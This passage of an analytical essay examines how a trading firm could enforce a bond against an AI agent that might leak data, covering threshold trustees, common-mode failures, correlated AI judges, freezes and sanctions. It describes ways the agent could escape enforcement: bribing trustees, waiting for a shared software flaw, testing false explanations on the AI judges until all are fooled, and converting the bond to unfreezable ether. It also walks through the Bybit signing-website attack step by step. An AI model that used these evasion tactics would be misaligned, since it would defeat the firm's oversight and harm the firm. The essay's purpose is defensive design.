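The judgment values the assets moved on 7 July at more than $127 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts the sister's transfers at about $107 million, so estimates of the total loss depend partly on whether they include those transfers. International Business Times' *MultiChain Abnormal Transfers Have The Markings Of A Rug Pull, Chainalysis Suggests* reports that Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, thought somebody might have compromised the administrators' keys but left open whether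 an outsider or an insider was responsible. More than two years later, The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* (2025) still described the thieves as unidentified.

The court did not establish how the theft happened. Multichain failed to defend the case, so the judge relied mainly on the customer's version and said he was making no finding on its merits. Multichain's team also had a reason to blame an absent boss, but it damaged the company by admitting in its statement that one person had the control Multichain had promised nobody would have.

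If the statement is accurate, Multichain suffered both kinds of failure through one account. Zhaojun's detention locked out the operators, and someone with access to the account could then take the money. If a sole key holder has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable, or of being compromised, the arrangement has the same chance of failing in that way. That is nearly twelve times the chance for five independent trustees with the same individual risk under a 3-of-5 rule.

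Before relying on its trustees, the firm should find out who pays for each one's server, who can reset the passwords and who keeps the backups. It should also have the trustees sign a harmless test message several times, each time with a different trustee and all of that trustee's accounts offline. A test with Zhaojun's account offline would have exposed the dependence on it.

### Whether the trustees will sign

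Trustees who are able to sign may still decide not to, because ordering a forfeiture risks a lawsuit from the agent's owner, or worse, and a trustee who does nothing can claim to have been unsure. Each may also hope that three others will sign instead.

Circle, which issues the dollar-backed token USDC and can freeze it, has faced a similar choice. In April 2026 its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said the company does not freeze wallets without a formal legal basis (PYMNTS, *Circle CEO Defends Company's Response to Stablecoin Hacks*, 2026). Critics had complained that about $230 million in USDC moved between blockchains for several hours after a theft from the trading platform Drift Protocol. When users sued, Circle argued that accusing it of inaction was not enough to support their claims (Price, *Circle Says It's Not Liable To Crypto Users For Drift Hack*, 2026). Circle had not agreed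 to collect a bond for those users, whereas a trustee's contract can create a duty to act.

That contract should also pay trustees a fee for any signed decision they deliver by the deadline, whether for or against forfeiture. Paying them only for ordering forfeiture would give them a reason to convict innocent agents. The firm should also promise to cover their legal costs and set the money aside in advance, in case the agent bankrupts it.

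Fees alone are unlikely to prevent bribery. Under 3-of-5, the agent can block collection by paying three trustees to stay silent, and it has to pay them only if somebody proves the breach. Suppose each trustee forfeits a deposit of x for failing to answer and would accept any bribe larger than that. Defection doesn't pay if

0.9 × 3x ≥ $4 million

so each trustee needs a deposit of about $1.5 million. The five deposits would total $7.4 million and cost about $370,000 a year at 5 percent interest, and the owner or the firm would have to pay for that on top of the trustees' fees.

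The deposits also put honest trustees at risk. An agent could cut a trustee's connection until the deadline passed, and the trustee would lose $1.5 million. Long deadlines and several independent ways to submit an answer would reduce this risk.

A deposit won't persuade a trustee who fears for their life to sign. The firm can reduce this risk by appointing institutions with staff in several places, so that threatening one employee does not stop the institution from signing.

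## When independent enforcers fail together

The calculations for 3-of-5 control treated the five trustees as independent. If all five use the same signing software, an agent that finds one flaw in it may be able to defeat them all with a single attack.

This would be a common-mode failure, in which several supposedly independent parts fail through one shared cause. It differs from coincidence, where three trustees fail in the same week for unrelated reasons, and from collusion, where they agree to help the agent. Appointing more trustees makes a coincidence less likely, and deposits can deter collusion, but neither helps much when the trustees all rely on the same faulty program and don't know anything is wrong. The firm has to find what the trustees share and make sure that some of them can work without it.

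### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that one flaw exposes every trustee. Otherwise the agent has a 10 percent chance against each of them separately, as before. The chance that it captures a 3-of-5 arrangement is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0086 = 0.028

or about 2.8 percent, more than three times the earlier figure.

| Arrangement | No shared flaw | 2% chance of a shared flaw | 1% chance of a shared flaw |
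|---|---|---|---|
| One trustee | 10% | 11.8% | 10.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.86% | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.09% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Moving from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 makes capture almost ten times less likely if the trustees have no shared flaw. When a shared flaw is possible, the four extra trustees reduce the risk only from 2.8 to 2.1 percent, and no number of trustees can bring it below 2 percent. Halving the chance of the shared flaw reduces the risk more than adding four trustees, and may cost less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because a flaw that exposes every trustee defeats 5-of-5 as easily as 3-of-5.

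These percentages also understate the danger from a patient agent. Two percent may be a fair estimate for the firm, which doesn't know whether the software has a flaw. But an agent can keep its promise while it searches for a flaw, and attack only if it finds one that makes success almost certain. In that case s is close to zero when it attacks, and a larger bond won't deter it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

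Engineers have tried to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces this method to 1978 and notes that people are experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of the method. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with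 those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 percent of the inputs. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

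Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that when three points lie on a straight line, the point where the program measures the angle can be either between the other two or at one end. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, which suggests that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone.

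Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer. A designer who assumed independence would have been right to use three programs but would have greatly overestimated their safety.

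The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and from his former students. They argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs, the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

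Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Two different faults can make two programs fail together. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs that had confirmed their result. One of their critics, John Kelly, worked on that experiment, which makes the confirmation more convincing. But it was not entirely independent, because Knight also co-wrote the paper on it, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

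Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested, and their programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines each. They also studied accidental failures. A defecting agent would look for the rare input on which several versions of the trustees' software fail together, rather than send random inputs.

### Three genuine signatures at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, thieves emptied an Ethereum wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The wallet required approval from at least three authorised signers. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ETH, and attributes the theft to Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea. *The Bybit Incident* (Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu, 2025) puts the loss at about $1.5 billion.

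The thieves needed neither stolen keys nor a dishonest signer. According to Rivas and colleagues, the theft took four steps:

1. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, the supplier of the wallet software and of the website that Bybit's staff used to approve transactions.
2. They altered the website so that it worked normally except when Bybit's signers were approving a transaction from this wallet.
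3. The signers saw what appeared to be a routine internal transfer. They actually signed a transaction that replaced the program controlling the wallet.
4. The wallet's contract checked the signatures, which were genuine, and carried out the transaction. The attackers then withdrew the money.

The signers had separate keys but relied on the same website to see what they were signing. Some signing devices can display a transaction's details, which could have given the signers a second view, but these details were mostly long strings of code, and Bybit had approved a similar-looking operation in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the website and did not check carefully.

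More signers would not have prevented the theft if they had all used the same website. Barda and colleagues recommend checking each transaction through several independent channels, and Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate service that checks transactions against fixed rules. They also argue that Bybit's wallet could do far more than Bybit needed. A contract limited to ordinary transfers would have been easier to display in plain language.

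This last idea suits bonds particularly well. An exchange must be able to pay many addresses, but a bond needs only two outcomes, return to the owner or forfeiture to a destination the parties chose in advance. If the contract allows nothing else and nobody can replace its program, trustees misled by a false display can't send the $10 million to a stranger. They could still release the bond when they meant to forfeit it. A two-day delay before either outcome takes effect would give them time to check the pending decision with different software and cancel it if it's wrong.

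### The wrong chain on Holesky

Three days after the Bybit theft, a shared fault disrupted Holesky, a test network where Ethereum's developers try out upgrades with worthless coins. Every Ethereum node runs an execution client, which processes transactions, and a consensus client, which handles the voting. Several teams write competing versions of each, partly so that a bug in one does not stop the network.

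Three of the five teams that write execution clients had the wrong address for the contract that accepts validators' deposits, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) explains that some clients used the address from Ethereum's main network, while others had no setting for Holesky and fell back on a blank address. Despite these different faults, all three clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted an invalid block after the upgrade on 24 February, while the other two rejected it.

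Most validators ran one of the three. ChainSafe's *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, from the developer of a consensus client, reports that 65 percent of the stake had voted for the wrong chain 49 minutes after the upgrade. The share then reached 71 percent, enough to complete the first of two voting rounds needed to make a checkpoint final. To stop the second round from succeeding, ChainSafe and another team switched off their validators. ChainSafe had about 6 percent of the stake, and all its validators ran Geth. It thinks an unrelated bug may have helped prevent a worse outcome by keeping some of its validators offline at the start.

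The slashing rules then made it hard for validators to return to the correct chain. Many had already cast votes that started from a checkpoint on the wrong chain. The correct chain had no checkpoint that recent with two-thirds backing, so a new vote there had to start from an older one and would have been a surround vote, which is slashable. Validators run protective software that refuses to sign such votes, so honest operators could either not vote or turn off the protection and accept slashing.

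| Date in 2025 | State of the correct chain |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Validators produced 12 to 25 percent of the expected blocks |
| 28 February | Operators tried to return together with their protection switched off, but too few took part |
| Early March | Participation reached 53 percent, and developers expected finality around 28 March |
| 10 March | Participation passed two-thirds, and the chain finalised at 19:21 UTC |

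The first figure comes from *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes* and the 53 percent from Blockworks' *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet*. Coinspeaker's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade Attains Finality on Holesky Testnet Overcoming Disruption* (2025) confirms the final recovery, which came almost 14 days after the upgrade.

Beiko and Havel credit the recovery to operators who coordinated their return. The inactivity leak probably helped as well, since two weeks is about how long it takes to restore finality when 40 percent of the stake is inactive. But even after finality returned, so many validators were waiting to exit that the queue was full for about a year and a half, and the developers replaced Holesky with a new test network.

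The nodes also struggled to keep running. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that Lighthouse, another consensus client, treated the wrong chain as correct because most of the stake had backed that chain, and had trouble finding other nodes that held the correct one. Its data grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte because it couldn't discard old records without finality. Nodes ran out of memory and crashed, so a fault in the execution clients had disrupted consensus clients that didn't have the fault themselves.

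On Ethereum's main network, stakes are real money. If 71 percent of the stake there had followed a faulty client and then returned by casting surround votes, honest operators would have lost their entire stakes, because the correlation penalty treats so many simultaneous offences as an attack. Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, acknowledged that the recovery method would not be viable there, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum grapples with unexpected Holesky setback in Pectra upgrade testing*.

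The main network has come through smaller shared faults. After an upgrade in December 2025, a fault in the consensus client Prysm cut participation from about 97 to 77 percent. Ethereum's *Post Fusaka issues summary* notes that the drop roughly matched Prysm's share of the network. More than two-thirds of the stake kept voting, and participation recovered within about six hours. The May 2023 interruption to finality was worse because two consensus clients had the same weakness. Both used too much computing power on mostly worthless votes, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*.

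The damage therefore depends on how much stake runs the faulty software. If less than one-third does, the rest can carry on. Between one-third and two-thirds, the fault can stop finality, and above two-thirds it can cause a wrong history to be finalised. An agent that wants to avoid forfeiture can prepare its theft and wait for such a fault instead of causing one, knowing that the firm may be unable to finalise a claim for days or weeks.

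### AI models as judges

The trading firm might also use AI models to monitor the agent or judge evidence of a leak. Three models from three companies cost much less than three lawyers and appear to be independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random guesses among the wrong answers would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

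Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. But more accurate models also made errors that were more alike, even across different companies and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

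Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key marks a correct answer as wrong, accurate models will agree on that answer and all be counted as wrong. This could explain part of the link with accuracy, but probably not the whole pattern. Kim and colleagues also tested 20 models that rated how well applicants fitted a job, and their errors, measured against human ratings, were also correlated.

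These percentages do not measure how often a panel of AI judges would reach the wrong verdict on a bond. If the only verdicts are "breach" and "no breach", two judges that are both wrong always agree, so the firm needs to know how often they are wrong at the same time.

Suppose each of three judges is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 2.8 percent. Now suppose that 6 percent of cases mislead all three, and that each judge also makes enough independent errors to reach 10 percent overall. The majority is then wrong in about 6.5 percent of cases, so the panel is only slightly better than one judge.

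Choosing the most accurate models may not solve this. If three judges were each wrong in 4 percent of cases, and all three shared three-quarters of those errors, their majority verdict would be wrong in about 3 percent of cases. Three independent judges, each wrong in 10 percent of cases, would do slightly better.

Kim and colleagues also studied models grading other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A judge built on the same model as the agent might therefore accept conduct that a different judge would question. The firm should choose judges from companies other than the agent's and test each judge on cases whose answers people have verified.

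Deliberate deception makes shared errors more dangerous. If the agent can use the same models as the judges, it can privately test false explanations on them until one convinces all three. The judges might also influence each other if they find a way to communicate despite the firm's attempts to isolate them.

The same concern applies to AI-written programs. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found that code from a language model varied less than the code in its training data. Five versions of a signing program from one model may look different but reflect the same misunderstanding, much as the students' programs did.

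### What diversity removes and what it costs

| What differs between trustees | Shared cause it removes | What they may still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A bug or tampering in one product | The specification and the hard parts of the task | Several systems to maintain |
| Operator | One person's theft, mistake or arrest | Suppliers, such as a cloud company | More fees and slower decisions |
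| Jurisdiction | One court order or police raid | The blockchain and the currency of the bond | Lawyers in each country, and possibly conflicting orders |
| AI model | One company's outage or hidden bias | Similar training data and errors | More testing, and perhaps a weaker model |

Each kind of diversity among enforcers protects against only one cause of joint failure. Trustees in five countries can still all use the same website, as Bybit's signers did, and five different programs can still run under one person's account, which was Multichain's problem.

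No single product, supplier or country should cover as many trustees as the agent has to defeat. Under 3-of-5 control the agent has to defeat three, so no more than two trustees should share anything important. With five trustees, the firm needs at least three signing programs, three hosting companies and three legal systems. Five of each would be safer, but going from one to three removes the worst danger.

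After Holesky, two development teams drew opposite conclusions about running many different clients. ChainSafe planned to run all five execution clients in equal numbers. The Besu team had been running five consensus clients alongside its own software and found them time-consuming to maintain during the crisis. The team said in Ethereum's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that it would move to two larger nodes running the clients that had been most stable. The choice depends on staffing, since a small team that can't keep five systems updated may create more faults than it avoids.

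The Besu team also suggested that execution clients work towards a shared configuration. A shared configuration would have prevented the three separate mistakes with the deposit address, but an error in it would reach all five clients, including the two that were right on Holesky. Beiko and Havel describe a safer alternative, in which operators can read and check each client's settings before an upgrade. The teams would still prepare their settings separately, so a disagreement between clients would reveal a mistake.

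### Testing for independence

Taking one trustee's accounts offline at a time would have exposed Multichain's weakness, but this test can miss a supplier that several trustees share. The firm should also list every product and service that more than one trustee needs in order to sign, and run a drill with each one switched off for everyone who uses it. If three trustees can't sign during a drill, the firm has found a common-mode failure that the agent could exploit.

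Drills can also test the trustees' judgement. The firm could show them a harmless transaction with a false description and record who approves it. Suppose each of the five trustees is fooled in 10 percent of drills. If they fail independently, each pair will be fooled together in about 1 percent. Five trustees form ten pairs, so over 100 drills the firm should count about ten joint failures, where each pair fooled in the same drill counts as one. If it counts 40, the trustees probably share a weakness. The firm can test AI judges the same way, by comparing their joint errors on verified cases with the number expected if they erred independently.

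However, a clean record provides little evidence about rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when a system has to be extremely reliable. To be 95 percent confident that three trustees will fail together less than once in 1,000 attempts, the firm would need about 3,000 drills without a joint failure, which would take 58 years at one drill a week.

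## Freezes, blacklists and sanctions as a second line

If the trustees fail together and the $10 million bond moves from the contract to an address the agent controls, an outsider may still be able to freeze it there. A freeze is an order by a token issuer, an exchange, a network council or a court that stops an asset from moving.

Forfeiture follows rules that both parties accepted before the breach. A freeze requires a third party's decision and usually comes after the bond has moved, so the firm has to persuade that party to act quickly. A freeze also leaves the firm unpaid, because the asset stays frozen until someone with authority decides who should have it. This matters less for deterrence, since an agent whose bond is permanently frozen has lost it even if the firm never collects it.

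### Who can freeze what

The best-known dollar-backed tokens are USDT, which Tether issues, and Circle's USDC. Each runs on a smart contract that records how much every address holds, and the issuer can add addresses to a blacklist. In simplified form, a transfer works like this:

```
transfer(sender, recipient, amount):
    require sender is not on the blacklist
    require recipient is not on the blacklist    # USDC only
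    move amount from sender to recipient
```

A blacklisted holder of USDC can neither send nor receive it. The USDT contract on Ethereum checks only the sender, so a blacklisted address can still receive tokens but cannot send them. Tether can also destroy a blacklisted balance and issue the same amount to someone else, which comes close to forfeiture.

An exchange can block a customer's account because it holds the customer's assets, but it first has to recognise a suspicious deposit. After thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance on 29 October 2026, the exchange compiled a list of 26,000 addresses linked to the theft. It can add more as investigators trace the stolen funds, according to DL News' *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*.

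Some networks have a council with emergency powers. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and any nine of them can change the contracts on Ethereum that control the network. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written report that draws on a technical analysis, describes how the council took assets from addresses whose keys it did not have:

1. It replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that could send transactions in the name of any address.
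2. It used this version to move the thief's assets to an address that only a vote of Arbitrum's token holders can unlock.
3. It restored the original contract within the same Ethereum transaction.

The forced transfers also used up the next serial numbers at the thief's address, which voided any transactions the thief had already signed with those numbers.

The agent can block the council by disabling four members. If an attack has an independent 10 percent chance of disabling each council member, it blocks the council 2.6 percent of the time.

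The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people, companies and blockchain addresses that Americans may not deal with. OFAC cannot freeze tokens itself, so it relies on issuers and exchanges to act on the list. Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2026) reports that OFAC added four addresses to its entry for Iran's central bank on 14 July 2026. Tether froze about $130 million in them, according to The Paypers' *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*.

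| Who acts | What they can stop | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Token issuer | Its own tokens, at any address | Ether, bitcoin and other issuers' tokens |
| Exchange | Assets in its customers' accounts | Assets in private wallets |
| Network council | Assets on its own network | Assets on other networks |
| OFAC or a court | Dealings by people and companies that have to obey it | People who ignore it, and programs nobody controls |

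Freezes, blacklists and sanctions cannot directly stop a defector who holds the keys from moving ether on Ethereum or bitcoin on Bitcoin. IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* cites an estimate by TRM Labs, a blockchain tracing company, that the Binance thief still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies. Ethereum's users could in principle take the ether back with a fork, as they did in 2016, but a fork needs far more support than a freeze.

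### How much gets frozen, and how fast

Three large thefts show how much the results vary.

| Theft | Taken | Frozen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.4 billion | About $54 million | 3.8% |
| Kelp DAO, April 2026 | $292 million | $71 million | 24% |
| Binance, October 2026 | $6.36 billion | About $2.7 billion | 42% |

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported the Bybit share two months after the theft. By then 28 percent of the money had become untraceable. The Kelp DAO figure counts only Arbitrum's freeze, and the Binance figures come from TRM Labs.

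The type of asset explains much of the difference. The Bybit thieves took ether and tokens that represent staked ether, and no issuer can freeze ether. Much of what was stolen in the Binance case was in dollar-backed tokens, which account for $2.67 billion of the total frozen.

The speed of a freeze also matters. Most of the Binance money moved in about 20 minutes. Tether says it froze the USDT within 30 minutes of the attack, so the thieves had moved those tokens but not yet exchanged them for something Tether could not freeze. Arbitrum's council acted the next day. Binance announced on 18 November, 20 days after the theft, that a court in Abu Dhabi had issued a worldwide freezing order.

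An issuer may also be slow to act, or choose not to, as Circle's critics complained after the Drift theft. Circle froze more than $800 million after the Binance theft, which the FBI has blamed on North Korea, a country under heavy sanctions. A trading firm in a private dispute over leaked data cannot expect the same response.

A decision to freeze funds can itself warn the defector. AMLBot, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in 2025 that Tether's blacklisting required several signatures, and that the first appeared on the blockchain before the freeze took effect. It estimated that holders had moved about $78 million out of targeted addresses during such gaps since 2017. An agent watching the blockchain could react within seconds.

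In the running example, an attack that costs $1 million reduces s to 0.2, and deterrence requires an s of at least one third. If a freeze catches an escaped bond with probability f and the agent never gets the bond back, the new survival probability is

0.2 + 0.8f

This reaches one third when f is one sixth. The frozen shares for Kelp DAO and Binance would be enough, but the one for Bybit would not. The share of a theft that gets frozen is only a rough guide to the chance of catching a single bond.

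A prepared agent could reduce f almost to zero. It could use its own smart contract to collect the USDC bond and exchange it for ether in one transaction, leaving nobody time to intervene. The two-day delay that lets trustees cancel a mistaken release would also give Circle time to act. If Circle blacklists the recipient before the delay ends, the payment fails and the bond stays in the contract. With USDT, the payment to a blacklisted recipient would go through, but the agent could not spend it.

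Collecting funds takes much longer than freezing them. Tether says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT and returned about 1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by destroying tokens and issuing new ones. The returned amount is about 17 percent of the frozen total, or 22 percent excluding the recent Binance freeze. Some of the rest belongs to sanctioned parties, so Tether may never return it.

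### What the GENIUS Act requires

The GENIUS Act, which became US law in July 2025, requires issuers of dollar-backed tokens in the United States to be able to freeze them. Issuers must have the technical means to comply with lawful orders, and must comply with them. Foreign issuers must do the same for American exchanges to offer their tokens.

A lawful order under the Act can require the issuer to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or to prevent their transfer. It has to meet several conditions:

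- A court or an authorised federal agency issues it under federal law.
- It is final and valid.
- It identifies the tokens or accounts with reasonable particularity.
- The law allows somebody to review it or appeal against it.

The Act does not require Circle to act on a telephone call from the trading firm. The firm would first have to obtain an order, and the agent needs only seconds to exchange the tokens. An order based only on state contract law may not qualify, though one based on trade secret theft might, because that can also break federal law. The word "final" might also give an issuer grounds to question an emergency order.

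Regulators are still turning the Act into detailed rules. OFAC and the Treasury's financial crimes office proposed sanctions and anti-money-laundering standards in April 2026, according to Gibson Dunn. In June the two main bank regulators proposed matching rules for the issuers they supervise, and a group of agencies proposed that issuers verify their customers' identities. All were still proposals in mid-August. The Act takes effect by 18 January 2027, even if the final rules are late.

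### Tornado Cash and code that nobody owns

Sanctions have a different limit when the target is a program. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. Users pay fixed amounts into a common pool and later withdraw them to new addresses. A cryptographic proof shows that each user made a deposit without revealing which one. OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder more than $7 billion.

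Six users sued, and in November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. OFAC had relied on a law that lets the government block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can stop others from using it. The developers had permanently given up control of the contracts at issue in 2020, so nobody could alter them, switch them off or exclude a user.

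The Treasury also argued that the programs were contracts or services, which its rules treat as property. The court answered that a contract needs at least two parties. It also said that a service requires somebody to perform it, whereas these programs were tools that people used. It left Congress to fill any gap in the law.

The sanctions on Tornado Cash had not stopped its contracts from running. They deterred law-abiding users and the companies that ran convenient websites for them, but a North Korean hacker could still send a transaction directly to the contracts. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The next month, a trial judge declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

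The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it covers only code that nobody can change. OFAC can still sanction the people behind a program, or contracts that somebody controls. But an agent that has exchanged its bond for ether can send the ether through contracts that nobody can change, and no sanction will stop those contracts from processing the transfer.

A bond contract that nobody can alter might be protected from sanctions in the same way, but the tokens inside it would not be. Right after the 2022 listing, Circle froze about 75,000 USDC at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses. Circle could do this without changing the Tornado Cash code because its own contract records who holds USDC.

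### Kelp DAO and a dispute over who collects

Kelp DAO stakes ether for depositors and issues them a token called rsETH as a receipt. On 18 April 2026 an attacker took 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from the bridge that carries the token between blockchains. The bridge relied on a single verifier. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that LayerZero, which supplied the software, blamed Kelp DAO for having no second check, and that Kelp DAO replied that this setup was LayerZero's default.

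The attacker then used stolen rsETH as collateral to borrow real ether from Aave, a lending platform. This left Aave with bad debt; estimates range from about $190 million to $230 million. The attacker moved some of the ether to Arbitrum.

Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April, about two days after the KelpDAO theft. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that law enforcement had given the council information about the attacker's identity. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* describes the intervention as an upgrade of a contract on Ethereum, a method the council used again in October. Within hours of the freeze, the attackers had sent another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin through a service the council could not control.

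Aave, Kelp DAO and LayerZero led a recovery fund called DeFi United, which collected more than $311 million in pledges. The frozen ether was to be its largest contribution. On 30 April, Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network, began voting on whether to release the ether.

On 1 May lawyers for three groups of families served the DAO with a restraining notice that forbade it to transfer the ether, on pain of contempt of court. *[Constitutional] AIP*, Gerstein's post on Arbitrum's governance forum, reproduces the notice. The families hold judgments against North Korea from 2010, 2015 and 2016 totaling about $877 million before interest. They argued that North Korea's Lazarus group had carried out the theft, so the ether was North Korean property that they could collect.

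Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, points out that the freeze brought the ether within reach of American courts. The families could not have collected anything from the hackers' anonymous wallet, but once the council moved the ether to an address the DAO controlled, they had someone to serve with a notice.

Aave's company asked the court to cancel the notice, arguing that nobody had proved Lazarus was responsible and that a thief does not own what it steals. If the notice stayed in force, the company wanted the families to post a cash bond of at least $300 million to cover the damage, according to The Defiant's *Aave Asks Court to Vacate Restraining Notice Targeting Recovered Kelp DAO Assets*. The company also warned that in future thefts "no one would dare to stop a thief" if the reward was a legal battle, according to Gilbert, a reporter for DL News.

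The DAO's vote was 90.96 percent in favour of release, with the rest abstaining, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO Approves $70M ETH Release Despite Court-Imposed Restraining Order* reports that another 35 days of voting and waiting remained before the ether could move, and warns that members might be personally liable if they defied the notice.

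Judge Margaret Garnett removed that risk on 8 May. Her order allowed the DAO to vote on the transfer and send the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave's company, and it protected everyone who took part. But yyctrader explains in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* that the restraint would follow the ether, because the company had agreed to obey the notice as if the families had served it directly. The judge did not decide who was entitled to the money.

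On 13 May she found that Aave had not shown an immediate danger of further losses, and she set a hearing for 5 June. According to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026), she asked both sides, among other things, whether a hacker who deceives a program gains more of a legal interest than an ordinary thief, which law ranks the competing claims, and whether anyone could identify the victims and pay each a fair share.

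The May orders allowed the ether to be transferred but did not decide who owns it. Under the New York rule quoted in the notice, the restraint can last until 1 May 2027 unless the court lifts it or the families' judgments are satisfied first. The depositors did not have to wait for the outcome, because other contributors had replaced the missing collateral by late May, according to Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack*.

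The freeze worked as a penalty, because the attacker lost $71 million no matter who collects it, but it was much less useful as compensation. A similar dispute has arisen over the $344 million in USDT that Tether froze in April 2026 and that OFAC linked to Iran's central bank. Patti (2026) reports in *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets* that a New York court has allowed families with judgments against Iran to try to seize those funds.

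The trading firm could face the same problem. If a freeze catches its escaped bond in a wallet belonging to the agent's owner, the owner's other creditors may claim the money. The Kelp DAO victims had no prior agreement about the ether that the council froze, but the firm can make one. It should take a formal security interest in the bond at the start, covering anything the agent exchanges it for, so that it ranks ahead of later claimants. Getting a court order early may also help, since Binance says some issuers and exchanges will return frozen assets only on a formal order (The Rio Times, *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi*, 2026).

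### Wrongful freezes and political pressure

Anyone who can freeze a thief's wallet can also freeze an honest person's. After Arbitrum's April freeze, Duo Nine objected that the network could now take assets from any wallet, given a good enough justification. The security researcher samczsun welcomed the freeze for protecting users. Basis Desk counts two uses of the power in 2026, both after very large thefts. This is reassuring, but two cases are a short record. Neither holder got a hearing before the freeze, and a hearing would have given the thief time to move the assets.

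It is easy to get an innocent party blocked. After OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash, somebody used it to send small, unsolicited amounts of ether to well-known people. Aave's website then blocked some of the recipients, including the entrepreneur Justin Sun, because its screening software flagged them for receiving the ether. An agent could do the same to the trading firm just before the firm tried to collect.

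A mistaken year-long freeze on $10 million would cost an honest owner about $500,000 at 5 percent interest. Under the New York rule, creditors who name specific property in a restraining notice are liable to its true owner for damage the restraint causes. The bond agreement could include a similar term requiring the firm to pay for any freeze it requests without good cause.

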